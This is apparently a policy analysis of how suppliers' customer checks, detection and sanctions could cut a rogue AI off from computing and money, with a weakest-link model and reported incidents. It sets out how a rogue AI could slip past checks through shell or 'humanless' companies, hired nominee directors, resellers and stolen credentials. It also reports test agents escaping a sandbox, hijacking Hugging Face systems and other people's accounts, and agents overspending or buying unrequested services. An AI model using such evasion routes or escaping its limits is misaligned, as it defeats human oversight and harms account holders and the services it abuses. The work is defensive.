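# Unwitting and negligent suppliers as the weakest link in isolating an AI

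## Suppliers, customers and what a supplier can know

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of any other responsible person. It needs computers, electricity and network connections, which it must either steal or get from firms that sell them. Isolation is the attempt to cut a rogue AI off from the computing, money and goods it needs by having suppliers refuse to serve it. But a supplier can refuse a rogue AI only if it recognises that it is dealing with one. A firm that believes it is renting servers to an ordinary start-up will keep renting them, even if it would refuse were it to learn the truth.

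### What a rogue AI has to buy

Large language models cost far more to run than most software. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a 2026 newsletter essay on AI agents that escape control, argues that this running cost is the only intrinsic limit on how far such agents could copy themselves. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, break the bill into parts. An agent funds itself over a given period if its expected revenue covers its costs:

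E(R) ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Inference means running the model, and retries are the money lost on failed attempts. Suppliers bill for most of the terms on the right. The paper notes that even an agent with plenty of money depends at first on one host or on an account tied to an identity, and that closing that account can stop the agent.

An AI has to pay its suppliers, but it has no legal identity with which to open a bank account. Qu and colleagues therefore expect such agents to use cryptocurrency, which whoever holds the cryptographic key can spend without a verified name. Some sellers of model access and cloud servers already accept it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025) treats acquiring cryptocurrency as virtually the same as acquiring resources, because it converts so easily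 into goods. That holds only while somebody accepts the coins, so an AI's ability to pay also depends on suppliers.

A cloud provider can end a customer's access at any moment, but nobody can retract an exported chip or control its later use (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). A chip dealer, unlike a cloud provider, therefore has to get the decision to supply a customer right before delivery.

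Ajeya Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems would need robots to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, etch chips and build data centres before they could do without people altogether. In January 2026, she thought a self-sufficient population of AIs was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Until then, AIs will depend on human suppliers, whose refusal to supply them can still affect them.

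In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases his plan for containing escaped systems on the same dependence. He describes a short window after an escape in which a system is capable but has no redundant infrastructure and still relies on computing that others can identify. His measures go as far as shutting down power grids. Refusal by suppliers is milder, so it is easier to use early and on weak evidence. But authorities may be unable to reach a system that has spread across consumer devices, and refusal does not stop a system from using hijacked machines. Qu and colleagues hold that central control by providers and governments affects the "prevalence, not existence" of self-funding agents. Part of the reason is that an agent may need only one supplier, so the most permissive supplier is the weakest link and determines how strong the isolation is.

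### Four kinds of supplier

Permissive suppliers differ in what they know. An unwitting supplier does not know whom it serves, despite having taken reasonable care. A negligent supplier does not know either, but would have known if it had taken reasonable care. A wilfully blind supplier suspects the truth and avoids confirming it. A willing supplier knows whom it serves and chooses to continue.

Suppose a three-week-old company called Larkfield wants to rent eight servers from a small cloud host with a dozen employees and a few racks of graphics processors. A rogue AI controls Larkfield, but the host does not know this.

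Suppose the host checks Larkfield carefully. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, recommends that internet service providers collect proof of identity, company details and banking details, for instance through a one-cent payment. It also recommends that the customer send in a verification code, because criminal hosts cycle through phone numbers and email addresses that can receive messages but not send them. Larkfield passes all these checks because its director, a man who took the job over the internet, shows his own passport and pays from a real account, so the host is an unwitting supplier.

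If instead the host asked only for an email address and a prepayment in cryptocurrency, and Larkfield had no human director to produce, the host is negligent, because a request for a passport and a video call might have ended the sale. A host that asks nothing when the hired director would have passed every check strictly fits neither definition, since it took no care and care would not have helped. For comparing remedies, it belongs with the unwitting, because forcing it to run the checks would not have stopped the rental. How much care is reasonable also depends on the size of the order, and eight thousand servers call for much more inquiry than eight.

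*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what a provider can observe after sign-up without opening a customer's files. The provider has billing information and basic technical data on hardware use, from which it can probably work out whether the customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing that takes. Finer details require access to the customer's code and data. The host may therefore know that Larkfield runs a large language model day and night, as many honest start-ups do, but it cannot tell from the processor load who, if anybody, gives the instructions.

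A technician might also notice that Larkfield answers support messages within seconds at any hour, and that its director has stopped joining calls. Suppose she tells her manager that she doubts there is a person behind the account. If he investigates seriously and finds nothing, the host's ignorance is still ordinary ignorance. If he has the same evidence but tells her to leave a good customer alone, the host is wilfully blind, because he has avoided finding out.

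Suppliers differ more clearly once they receive a complaint. Suppose a bank sends a host logs showing that Larkfield's servers are defrauding the bank's customers. A host that investigates and closes the account within the day has learned what it was missing and acted on it. One that works out what Larkfield is and keeps collecting rent becomes a willing supplier, even if its checks at sign-up were faultless. The label describes what a supplier knows about one customer at one time, so it can change. An unread complaints mailbox is negligence if nobody thought to staff it, and wilful blindness if the manager stopped reading because of what was arriving.

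Some complaints prove nothing, so a host that asks the bank for evidence isn't necessarily shielding Larkfield. But the same request can also be a way of stalling. CISA describes how bulletproof hosts, firms that knowingly serve criminals and ignore complaints, impose onerous documentation requirements before they will deal with a takedown request. These firms are the plainest example of willing suppliers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *"Bulletproof" Hosting Providers* (2025) contrasts such a firm, which advertises on underground platforms and ignores both police and victims, with a legitimate host, which may host malicious material unintentionally and would seek to remove it. Courts apply their own tests of what a supplier knew, and these may not match the distinctions above.

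### Finding the person behind the customer

The usual remedy for ignorance is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a supplier verifies a customer's identity, and often the purpose of the purchase, before or during service. Banks developed it to counter money laundering, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is one of several proposals to extend it to large cloud providers. The model is a standard of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. *Recommendation 10*, as published by FATF's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, requires a bank to identify the customer and verify that identity, identify the beneficial owner, understand the purpose of the relationship, and scrutinise transactions for as long as it lasts.

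The beneficial owner is the real person who controls or profits from a company. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, explains the idea with the example of a shoe business. If an artisan sells shoes in her own name, there is no hidden owner. If she forms a company and holds the shares herself, her name is in most commercial registers. If a second company holds the shares instead, a record of the legal owner shows only that company, and an investigator has to trace the chain of ownership to find her. She can lengthen the chain with trusts, offshore entities and directors that are themselves companies. FATF's *Transparency and beneficial ownership* says authorities often find it very hard to identify the real owner, particularly when the arrangement involves several countries.

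Many such chains contain a shell company, a legal entity with no substantial business, which can hide the person behind it. The FATF–Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) distinguishes it from a front company, which does real business as a disguise, and from a shelf company, which its founders register and then leave dormant. A shelf company would let Larkfield appear three years old instead of three weeks. None of this is improper in itself. According to guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), shell companies may have legitimate purposes, and a host that refused every firm without staff or premises would turn away many honest founders.

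The procedure assumes that a human is at the top of the chain. Tax Justice Network's *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022) defines an ultimate beneficial owner as a natural person. Knobel asks what happens when there is no such person. An AI agent could register a company online under an invented name with a fabricated passport image, buy a shelf company, or hire a nominee to appear on its behalf. He notes that incorporation in Estonia takes under two hours. He calls a company set up this way "humanless" and suspects that some may already exist, though nobody has checked.

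His scenario is speculative, but it exposes a weakness in an earlier suggestion by Egan and Heim. They proposed in a footnote that providers check that their customers are legitimate legal entities, so that a rogue AI could not rent computing. A humanless company might pass that check because its registration would be genuine. Knobel would require a person to appear physically when a company forms and whenever it changes hands. A paid nominee could still satisfy this rule, but he would be liable for what the company did, so he would have a reason to ask who is paying him.

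Resellers defeat identity checks even when they sign up honestly, because they rent capacity from a provider and rent it on to customers the provider never sees. If Larkfield were an honest reseller with a human owner, the host could run every check on it and learn nothing about the rogue AI among Larkfield's customers. Both CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate report that bulletproof hosts get capacity this way from legitimate providers that may not know it, so one willing supplier can depend on several unwitting ones.

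### Screening at sign-up and detection during service

The first three duties in Recommendation 10 apply mainly at the start of a customer relationship, and the fourth applies mainly after that. Screening at sign-up aims to keep out unacceptable customers. Its failures are measured by the miss rate, the share of approaches by such customers that end in service. Detection during service aims to find the unacceptable customers who got in, and is measured by service life, the time between the start of service and the customer's discovery and removal. Two technical tools can help at either stage. Bot detection uses behaviour, device or network signals to infer whether a visitor is software. Agent authentication proves cryptographically which AI agent is making a request and for whom it acts.

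Some weaknesses of sign-up screening have little to do with any one firm's diligence. A refused customer can split its order among several providers or jurisdictions, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Screening can also miss small customers. Egan and Heim designed their scheme for customers above a high threshold of computing because they were concerned with training frontier models, and they set aside the computing needed to run a model. A rogue AI that only had to keep a few copies of itself running might stay far below such a threshold.

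Detection can draw on more evidence, because the customer has already acted, but it takes time. Qu and colleagues describe a race in which an agent persists if it starts new copies faster than others take them down. If a host takes ten days to discover Larkfield, it ends one rental, but Larkfield may have used those days to open accounts with two other hosts. If discovery had taken an hour, there might have been no other accounts. Late discovery is worse with chips, because a seller who discovers the problem after delivery can only stop the next sale.

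Checking a customer closely also risks alerting it. Recommendation 10 lets a bank skip a check that it reasonably believes would tip off the customer, and file a report with the authorities instead. A host that grows suspicious faces the same risk. A sudden request for a video call with the director might resolve the host's doubts, or it might prompt Larkfield to move its copies elsewhere.

### Ignorance or willingness

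Would better screening and detection close more of the gaps in an AI's isolation than sanctions on suppliers that knowingly supply it?

The case for screening and detection is that most gaps in an AI's isolation come from suppliers' ignorance. Few firms would want a rogue AI as a customer, and a firm that hosts one unwittingly may stop once it is told. Better checks then lead more suppliers to refuse the AI instead of serving it by mistake, without anyone coercing them.

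Those who put sanctions first argue that willing suppliers would remain even if every honest host perfected its procedures, because identity checks do not stop a firm that does not care who its customers are. One such supplier may be enough to prevent an AI from being isolated. Sanctions on a supplier freeze its assets and forbid others to deal with it. Sanctions on a customer are different because suppliers must enforce them, so they fail wherever screening fails.

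The disagreement is about how suppliers respond when told that they are serving the AI. An unwitting supplier will stop, but a willing one will carry on. A threat may stop the willing supplier, and perhaps the wilfully blind one, but it cannot make an unwitting supplier stop something it does not know it is doing. The pressure has to fall on suppliers because, as Knobel observes, their customer is an AI agent, which cannot go to prison and may be indifferent to any penalty.

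The two remedies depend on each other. Bulletproof hosts lease from legitimate providers, so a provider that screens its customers better can cut off a willing supplier before any government acts. A sanctions order, in turn, works only if honest firms recognise the firm it names. CISA reports that a bulletproof host can obtain a new network identifier within two to five business days and move its addresses there. If it also changed its company name, providers would have to identify it when it signed up. CISA also sees a benefit in filtering that forces criminals onto hosts that respond to complaints. This would help isolate a rogue AI only if those hosts found it quickly.

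How much ordinary hosts' checks matter therefore depends on how much computing the willing suppliers own. If they own a few racks of old servers and lease the rest, ordinary hosts decide how far a rogue AI can grow, so their checks matter most. But if the suppliers own many modern processors, Larkfield can find somewhere to run even if every honest host refuses it.

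## AI agents that buy services: tests and incidents

Larkfield, the invented start-up in the previous section, had to open an account, pass the host's checks and pay the rent. AI agents, which are language models that can operate software and carry out a series of steps on their own, can already do some of this. Researchers have tested these skills separately under controlled conditions, and since spring 2026 several real suppliers have found agents among their users.

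### Tests of the separate skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that measure the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. The tests include passing the KYC checks that financial services require and buying computing from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

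The 11 tests cover obtaining a model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the model), obtaining computing power, installing the model, and keeping it running. The five best models of the third quarter of 2025 did well at getting money and computing power, but worse at installing a model on the computers and keeping access to them. Sign-up checks cover the steps that the models found easiest, because the harder steps come after a supplier has accepted the customer.

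AISI warns that the tasks are simplified versions of real actions and that success on them doesn't guarantee success outside the tests. Failure is more informative, because a model that can't pass a simplified identity check is unlikely to pass a bank's. The score from early 2023 was therefore good evidence that agents could not yet act as customers. The 2025 score no longer supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show how often a real supplier would accept an agent, which is what the miss rate measures.

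Real self-replication also requires an AI to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps. It would complete all four in only 13% of attempts:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

But a middling success rate is little reassurance, because an agent can keep trying other suppliers and needs only one permissive one. Ten independent attempts would give it a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the attempts would not be fully independent, because suppliers can warn each other and a clumsy failure may expose the agent.

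AISI judged the models it tested unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to do so unprompted. Two of its other findings are relevant to how long this may remain true. It cites outside data showing that openly downloadable models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A downloaded model can run on any sufficiently powerful server, and its developer cannot withdraw it from service as it could a closed model, so only the server's supplier can refuse to run it. AISI also examined more than 1,000 public connectors that let agents use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let an agent carry out transactions as well as read data. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check that the connectors worked as described.

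### Agents on their owners' accounts

In May 2026 an agent working for a hobbyist known as JertLinc bought far more computing than it needed to scan DN42, an experimental network that hobbyists run. The blogger Lantian documented the episode in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. On 9 May the agent posted a request to join the network, introducing itself as "a friendly AI agent" and naming JertLinc as its user. It then ran up a $6,531.30 bill with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, before the operator shut it down after about 24 hours.

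According to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), the agent ordered five servers with 48 virtual processors each for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Most of the bill came from a fault in which the agent ordered the same equipment again whenever the installation failed. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Cross identifies Lantian as the operator, but the agent named JertLinc in its own message.

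AWS billed the operator, a real customer, so the agent's orders would have looked valid, though oddly large for a hobbyist. The charges alerted the operator after about a day. DN42's members knew much sooner that they were dealing with an AI, because it had told them. They tried to wear it out with misleading material, but it kept going. They had no way to cut off its servers. AWS could have done so at any time, but it may not have known that an agent was placing the orders.

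Even a watchful account holder may not be able to detect an agent's spending much sooner than a day after it happens. Wiggers's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports practitioners' warnings that cloud billing lags about a day behind what an agent spends. It also describes a three-person agency that received a $14,000 AWS bill for one day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models. An identity check at sign-up could not have distinguished the attackers' orders from the agency's own, because the agency was a genuine customer and the attackers used its genuine keys.

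Another AWS customer, Christian Posta, asked an agent to repair a problem on his machine. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he had not requested, and he found out only after it had finished, according to *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026). Posta is an executive at the software company Solo.io, and Smith tells the story second-hand in an article about a Solo.io product for monitoring such agents, so the company had a reason to publicise it. Smith does not say whether the agent opened a new account or added services to an old one. Either way, the services were in Posta's name, so AWS had a real person on file. The case became known because Posta talked about it, and Smith mentions no warning from AWS.

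Asking the customer may not resolve such doubts, because the customer may not know either. Smith cites a survey that the identity company Okta commissioned in March 2026, in which 52% of employees admitted to using AI tools their employer had not approved, while 90% of executives were confident they knew which tools their organisation ran. If a cloud provider asked, an executive could sincerely confirm purchases that nobody at the company had decided to make.

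Waqas (2026), in *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform*, reports that an engineer at Railway, a cloud host, admitted to testing AI agents on the service of a competitor, Primcloud. Primcloud's founder says that the agents looked for customers' secrets and scanned the network. No data was lost. A host can observe this kind of behaviour once service has begun, but a sign-up check would have depended on whose name was on the account. If the engineer had signed up personally, the host would have found a real person with a job in the industry, and probably no reason to refuse. The admission also established that a person had set the agents going, which network traffic might not have shown.

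### Services that carried the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They took control of parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. The agents' activity passed through several outside services, apparently without the providers' knowledge.

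OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts, on four services, that the agents entered with login details they had found exposed online. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI's later technical report describes one account in particular, which belonged to a real user of a storage service the report calls Organization 1. The agents kept credentials, data and attack files in that account from 9 to 13 July. Organization 1 would have seen valid login details on an established account, which makes it an unwitting supplier. OpenAI found no effect on the service beyond the use of that one account.

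Organization 1 does not appear to have raised the alarm. Staff at OpenAI, which ran the agents, identified the account while tracing an alert from their own network on 19 July. Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked, had found the same account in its own investigation. These investigations ended the arrangement, which therefore lasted at most about eleven days, although the agents had stopped using the account after four.

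Modal, which rents out computing, was one step further from the agents. One of its customers had put an application on the open internet that ran anyone's code without a login, and an agent used it as a base for its work inside Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal confirmed this on 28 July, a day after Hugging Face published a technical account of the attack. Like a provider that rents to a reseller, Modal could not have found the agent by checking its own customer.

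The accounts differ on whether this was a break-in. OpenAI says the agent exploited the application to gain full control of the customer's container, the sealed-off space where the application ran. Modal stresses in *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* that the application was designed to run code from anyone, and that Modal's own isolation held. Modal's description makes the customer seem less like the victim of a break-in than a supplier that did not check who was using its application. Modal recommends requiring a login and restricting outbound connections, so "negligent" is the closest label for its customer. Even that label is uncertain, because a login might not have stopped agents that were collecting other people's credentials. The customer's identity is not public. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its account on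 30 July to attribute the application to an unknown third party.

The agents also used free public tools, including sites for pasting text and services that take screenshots of web pages. OpenAI found no compromise of accounts or platforms in these cases, and the agents used the tools as any visitor could. Few people would expect a screenshot service to verify its users' identities, so operators taking reasonable care would not have detected the agents. Each service contributed little, but together they helped the agents move data.

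In May, before the attack, OpenAI's agents in an unrelated run had used exposed user credentials to set up a small relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's network obtained credentials for OpenAI's own public cloud environment and created equipment there for directing internet traffic. Customer checks do not cover computing taken by intrusion. In this case, the cloud provider would have seen an order from OpenAI, a customer that any identity check would approve.

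Outside suppliers could not have stopped the agents from running by refusing service, because OpenAI was supplying the computing for the models. OpenAI had an early warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Staff traced the activity to agents in the same kind of hacking test, but the on-call responders misjudged the alert and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI stopped the active tests only after the alert of 19 July, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down the whole family of research models.

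The incident also involved keeping access, the skill that AISI had found weakest. According to OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a software service in its research network on 26 June and held it until the service failed on 4 July. After OpenAI closed that route, other agents found a new one, and on 19 July agents based on a different model regained control using material that earlier agents had left behind. These agents were after test answers and ran on OpenAI's machines, so they did not have to maintain or pay for a rented server. But because they kept and regained access in a working company's network, AISI's 2025 results are a poor guide to how quickly a 2026 agent would lose access.

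### Accounts with nobody behind them

In each of these incidents, a supplier or victim could eventually find an accountable person or company. JertLinc received a bill, Posta discovered services in his name, the Railway engineer admitted responsibility, and OpenAI shut down its models and published a report. For a purchase, the accountable party is normally the account holder, whom the supplier can bill and question, and who can stop the agent and may be liable for what it does. An agent without an accountable account holder might use an invented identity or the kind of company Knobel describes, which has no human owner, and then nobody would see the bill and question it.

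When an account belongs to a real customer, that customer may catch an agent the supplier missed, at no cost to the supplier. JertLinc's agent lasted a day because JertLinc did not want to pay for it. This protection works only if somebody is watching the account. Cross warns of agents that keep running after their project has ended and the team has moved to other work. If such an agent kept renting servers through the account of the company that deployed it, and nobody there controlled it any longer, it would meet the definition of a rogue AI, but the supplier's records would still show a verified company that paid on time.

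Stolen access creates a similar mismatch. The user at Organization 1 and the three-person agency with the $14,000 bill were both real, but neither controlled what happened in their accounts. Even a perfect identity check by the supplier would have confirmed who owned the accounts without revealing who was using them.

None of these incidents involved an agent that opened and paid for an account with no person behind it. That is weak evidence that no such account exists, because the incidents came to light through either a person on the customer's side (a surprising bill, a puzzled user, an engineer's admission) or, in the Hugging Face intrusion, a victim with a security team. A rogue AI that rented a few servers, paid promptly and attacked nobody would not be exposed in either way. Suppliers would have to recognise it by its behaviour, which raises the separate problem of telling an agent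 from a person.

Sanctions on suppliers would have made little difference in these cases, since there is no sign that any supplier knew what it was serving and chose to continue. Stricter identity checks would also have changed little where the account holder was genuine. Spending limits might have worked better. Cross recommends caps that apply before an order goes through, with a pause for human approval, and such a cap could have stopped JertLinc's agent within its first few orders. But a cap set by the account holder works only if the holder wants to restrain the agent. A rogue AI that controlled its own account could set any limit it liked, so the supplier would have to impose the cap.

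Identity checks are more useful against an agent that must open an account and has no person to pass the check for it. But stricter checks could shift the problem to accounts that real people have already opened, by making those accounts more valuable. In July, OpenAI's agents found other people's login details and used them.

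## A model of screening, detection and sanctions

A host that keeps a rogue AI off its servers protects everybody, including competitors that check nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and they traditionally assumed that its amount was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer described two other rules in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, as in a chain where each person is responsible for one link. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when many people pursue one prize and a single success serves them all. Varian applied the distinction to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), using city walls as an illustration. A wall of uneven height protects a city only as well as its lowest point does, but if a city has several walls, the highest one determines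 how well it is protected.

Isolation is a weakest-link problem when one supplier is enough to defeat it. If nineteen hosts refuse Larkfield but a twentieth rents it the eight servers it needs, the nineteen refusals achieve nothing.

### How much care suppliers choose to take

Varian supposes that each party chooses a level of effort x, pays c for each unit of it, and gains v if the system holds. With two parties and a weakest link, party i's expected payoff is:

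P(min(x₁, x₂)) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

Here P is the probability that the system holds, which rises with the smaller of the two efforts. For hosts, x is the care they take in checking customers. Each host has a level of care beyond which more checking costs it more than the extra protection is worth. Care settles no higher than the lowest of these levels, which is that of the host with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, because a stricter host gains nothing if the AI can use a laxer one. It can settle lower, since a host that expects others to do little has no reason to do more.

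This is fairly good news if all suppliers are alike, because a host that slackens can't rely on the others to make up for it. Varian finds that identical parties acting in their own interest choose the level of effort that is best for the group. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed both.

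But suppliers differ. A bulletproof host makes its money from customers that other hosts refuse, so it prefers to take almost no care. In a pure weakest-link case, its presence removes every other host's reason to check for rogue AIs. Varian also shows that when costs differ, reliability falls as the number of parties grows, because a larger group is more likely to include one for whom care is very expensive.

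A rule requiring every supplier to take a minimum level of care could make the least careful suppliers more careful. In *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) simulated 50 ransomware gangs attacking 5,000 organisations. The organisations did better when each had to spend at least 2% of its resources on security in every round than when each chose the amount that was best for itself. They take this as evidence that security is a weakest-link game. However, their minimum applied to every defender, while a real rule for hosts would apply only in the countries that enforce it.

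If the AI needs more than any one supplier will give it, the outcome depends on the total it can get from all of them. For example, it might need 100 chips when no permissive host has more than 50. Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as the extremes of a range that includes "weaker-link" cases, in which a low contribution does more damage than a high one can repair but does not determine the outcome alone. Isolation may fall in this middle range if the AI can use small hosts but works better on large ones.

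How much computing a rogue AI needs therefore matters, and it may not need much. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on a cluster nobody monitors. An AI might need only one account to survive, but it would need many to run thousands of copies.

### The chance of getting in once

The numbers from here on are invented, and the model illustrates how the remedies interact; it is not a forecast. Researchers have measured miss rates by posing as risky customers, in experiments that a later section describes.

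A supplier with miss rate m refuses the AI with probability 1 − m. If n suppliers decide independently, all of them refuse with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The chance that at least one accepts is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With 20 approaches, a miss rate of 10% gives the AI an 88% chance of getting through at least once. Halving the miss rate to 5% lowers that chance only to 64%, but a miss rate of 1% lowers it to 18%. When the AI needs only one supplier, screening has to improve drastically to make much difference.

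Even the drastic improvement depends on the AI giving up after 20 attempts. At a miss rate of 1%, about 210 approaches would restore its 88% chance of success. The protection therefore depends on what each approach requires in documents, deposits and perhaps a hired director. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes that cloud providers, financial services and online work platforms such as Upwork require strict identity checks or proof that the customer is human. Checks at a bank or a work platform could help a host that plays no part in them, because an AI that can't open accounts or hire people can make fewer credible approaches.

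Suppliers' miss rates also differ. Suppose nineteen hosts miss 1% of the time and one misses 50%. If the AI approaches each host once, its chance of getting past at least one is 59%. If the nineteen good hosts never missed, that chance would fall only to 50%, but if the lax host missed just 1% of the time, it would fall to 18%. A willing supplier in effect has a miss rate of 100%, so the AI's chance is 100% whatever the others do.

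### Checks that fail together

Suppliers' decisions are not independent if they buy their checks from the same vendor. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied this problem in hiring and noted that 700 companies used a single screening firm. They measured it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share expected if the decisions were independent. A result of 1 means that rejections coincide no more often than they would by chance.

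If twenty hosts screen customers independently and each misses the AI 10% of the time, all twenty will refuse it 12% of the time. If they use one identical check, all twenty will refuse it 90% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues use the ratio of these two rates, here 7.4, as their measure. In hiring, they worry about every employer rejecting the same applicant, but refusal by every host is the aim with a rogue AI. A shared check would also shut out any honest customer it misjudged from every host.

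Real checks probably lie between these extremes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models rate job applicants for simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview, but about 20% got none when the models chose. Part of that 20% may reflect agreement that some applicants were unsuitable. In a further simulation, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times likelier to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model. Similarly, a rogue AI would gain less from approaching many hosts if their checks were correlated.

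This advantage reverses when the AI needs a large quantity. With 20 approaches and a 10% miss rate, the AI wins two accounts on average whether the checks are independent or identical. But if they are identical, it gets no accounts 90% of the time and all 20 the other 10%. If each account provides eight chips, the AI needs 13 accounts to reach 100 chips, which is practically impossible with independent checks but has a 10% chance with identical ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes the general danger that an algorithm can be more accurate case by case and still expose everyone who uses it to the same failure.

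Buying models from different vendors might not restore independence between their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

### How much capacity the AI could hold

The chance of getting in once does not depend on how long an account lasts. The amount of computing an AI can hold does, so detection during service enters the calculation at this point. For suppliers that do not know whom they serve, whether unwitting or negligent, the capacity is:

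approaches per month × miss rate × capacity per account × service life

Suppose the AI approaches suppliers 100 times a month, 10% of approaches succeed, each success gives it an account with eight chips, and suppliers take three months to discover and close each account. The AI then opens ten accounts a month, which add 80 chips. It holds 80 chips after one month, 160 after two and 240 after three. From then on, it loses old accounts as fast as it opens new ones, so it stays at 240 chips.

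Halving the miss rate to 5% halves this to 120 chips. Cutting service life to one month instead reduces it to 80, and doing both reduces it to 40. Because the factors multiply, halving either one has the same effect, so the choice between them depends on how far suppliers can reduce each one and at what cost. A miss rate that is already low may be hard to halve, while a host that has never checked its existing customers might cut service life severalfold the first time it does.

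Either a one-month service life or the two improvements together would stop an AI that needs 100 chips, as long as nobody serves it knowingly, but neither would stop one that needs only a single account. The 40 chips represent five live accounts on average, and if new accounts open at random times, the chance that the AI has none at a given moment is below 1%. With a 5% miss rate, hosts would have to find each account within about a day to leave the AI without one most of the time (85%).

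### Adding willing suppliers

Willing suppliers add capacity that neither screening nor detection can remove directly. The table shows the AI's total capacity, in chips, for two amounts of willing supply. The column with no willing suppliers also shows the AI's capacity if sanctions work perfectly.

| Improvement by suppliers that do not know | No willing suppliers | Willing suppliers offer 50 | Willing suppliers offer 300 |
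|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 290 | 540 |
| Miss rate halved | 120 | 170 | 420 |
| Service life cut to one month | 80 | 130 | 380 |
| Both | 40 | 90 | 340 |

When willing suppliers offer 50 chips, better screening and detection together bring the AI down to 90, below its need of 100, without any sanctions. Sanctions alone leave it with 240. Sanctions would still be useful if hosts could make only one of the two improvements. For example, if hosts improved only detection, so that service life was one month, closing the willing suppliers would take the total from 130 to 80.

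When willing suppliers offer 300 chips, they alone provide more than the AI needs, so no improvement by honest hosts is enough. Sanctions alone also fail, because the AI still has 240 chips from honest hosts, so isolating it requires both. If hosts have made both improvements and hold the AI to 40 chips, sanctions must remove more than 240 of the 300. If hosts have only shortened service life, sanctions must remove more than 280.

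Sanctions alone would isolate the AI if honest suppliers unknowingly provided it with fewer chips. If the AI could make only 30 approaches a month, it would hold 72 chips through unwitting suppliers and 50 through willing ones, for a total of 122. Closing the willing suppliers would leave it with 72, few enough to isolate it without any change in anyone's checks.

Screening and detection can succeed alone only if willing suppliers offer less than the AI needs, and sanctions can succeed alone only if the other suppliers offer less than it needs. This is true no matter how good either remedy becomes. The less the AI needs, the harder it is for either remedy to succeed alone.

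### Nearly all alarms would be false

In the example, the improvements cost nothing. In practice, stricter checks also stop honest customers, and rogue AIs would be so rare that this would dominate a host's experience of them. Suppose one customer in 100,000 is a rogue AI, and a check catches 99% of rogue customers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 customers it would flag the rogue, almost certainly, and about 1,000 honest customers as well. An alarm would be right about once in 1,000 times:

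(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

This is the base-rate problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. Axelsson believed that if a much larger share of alarms were false, staff would soon learn to ignore them. A host whose staff did so would miss about as much as a negligent supplier, despite formally having a check.

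Catching the last 1% of rogue customers would barely change these odds, but reducing the share of legitimate customers wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.01% would make about one alarm in eleven correct.

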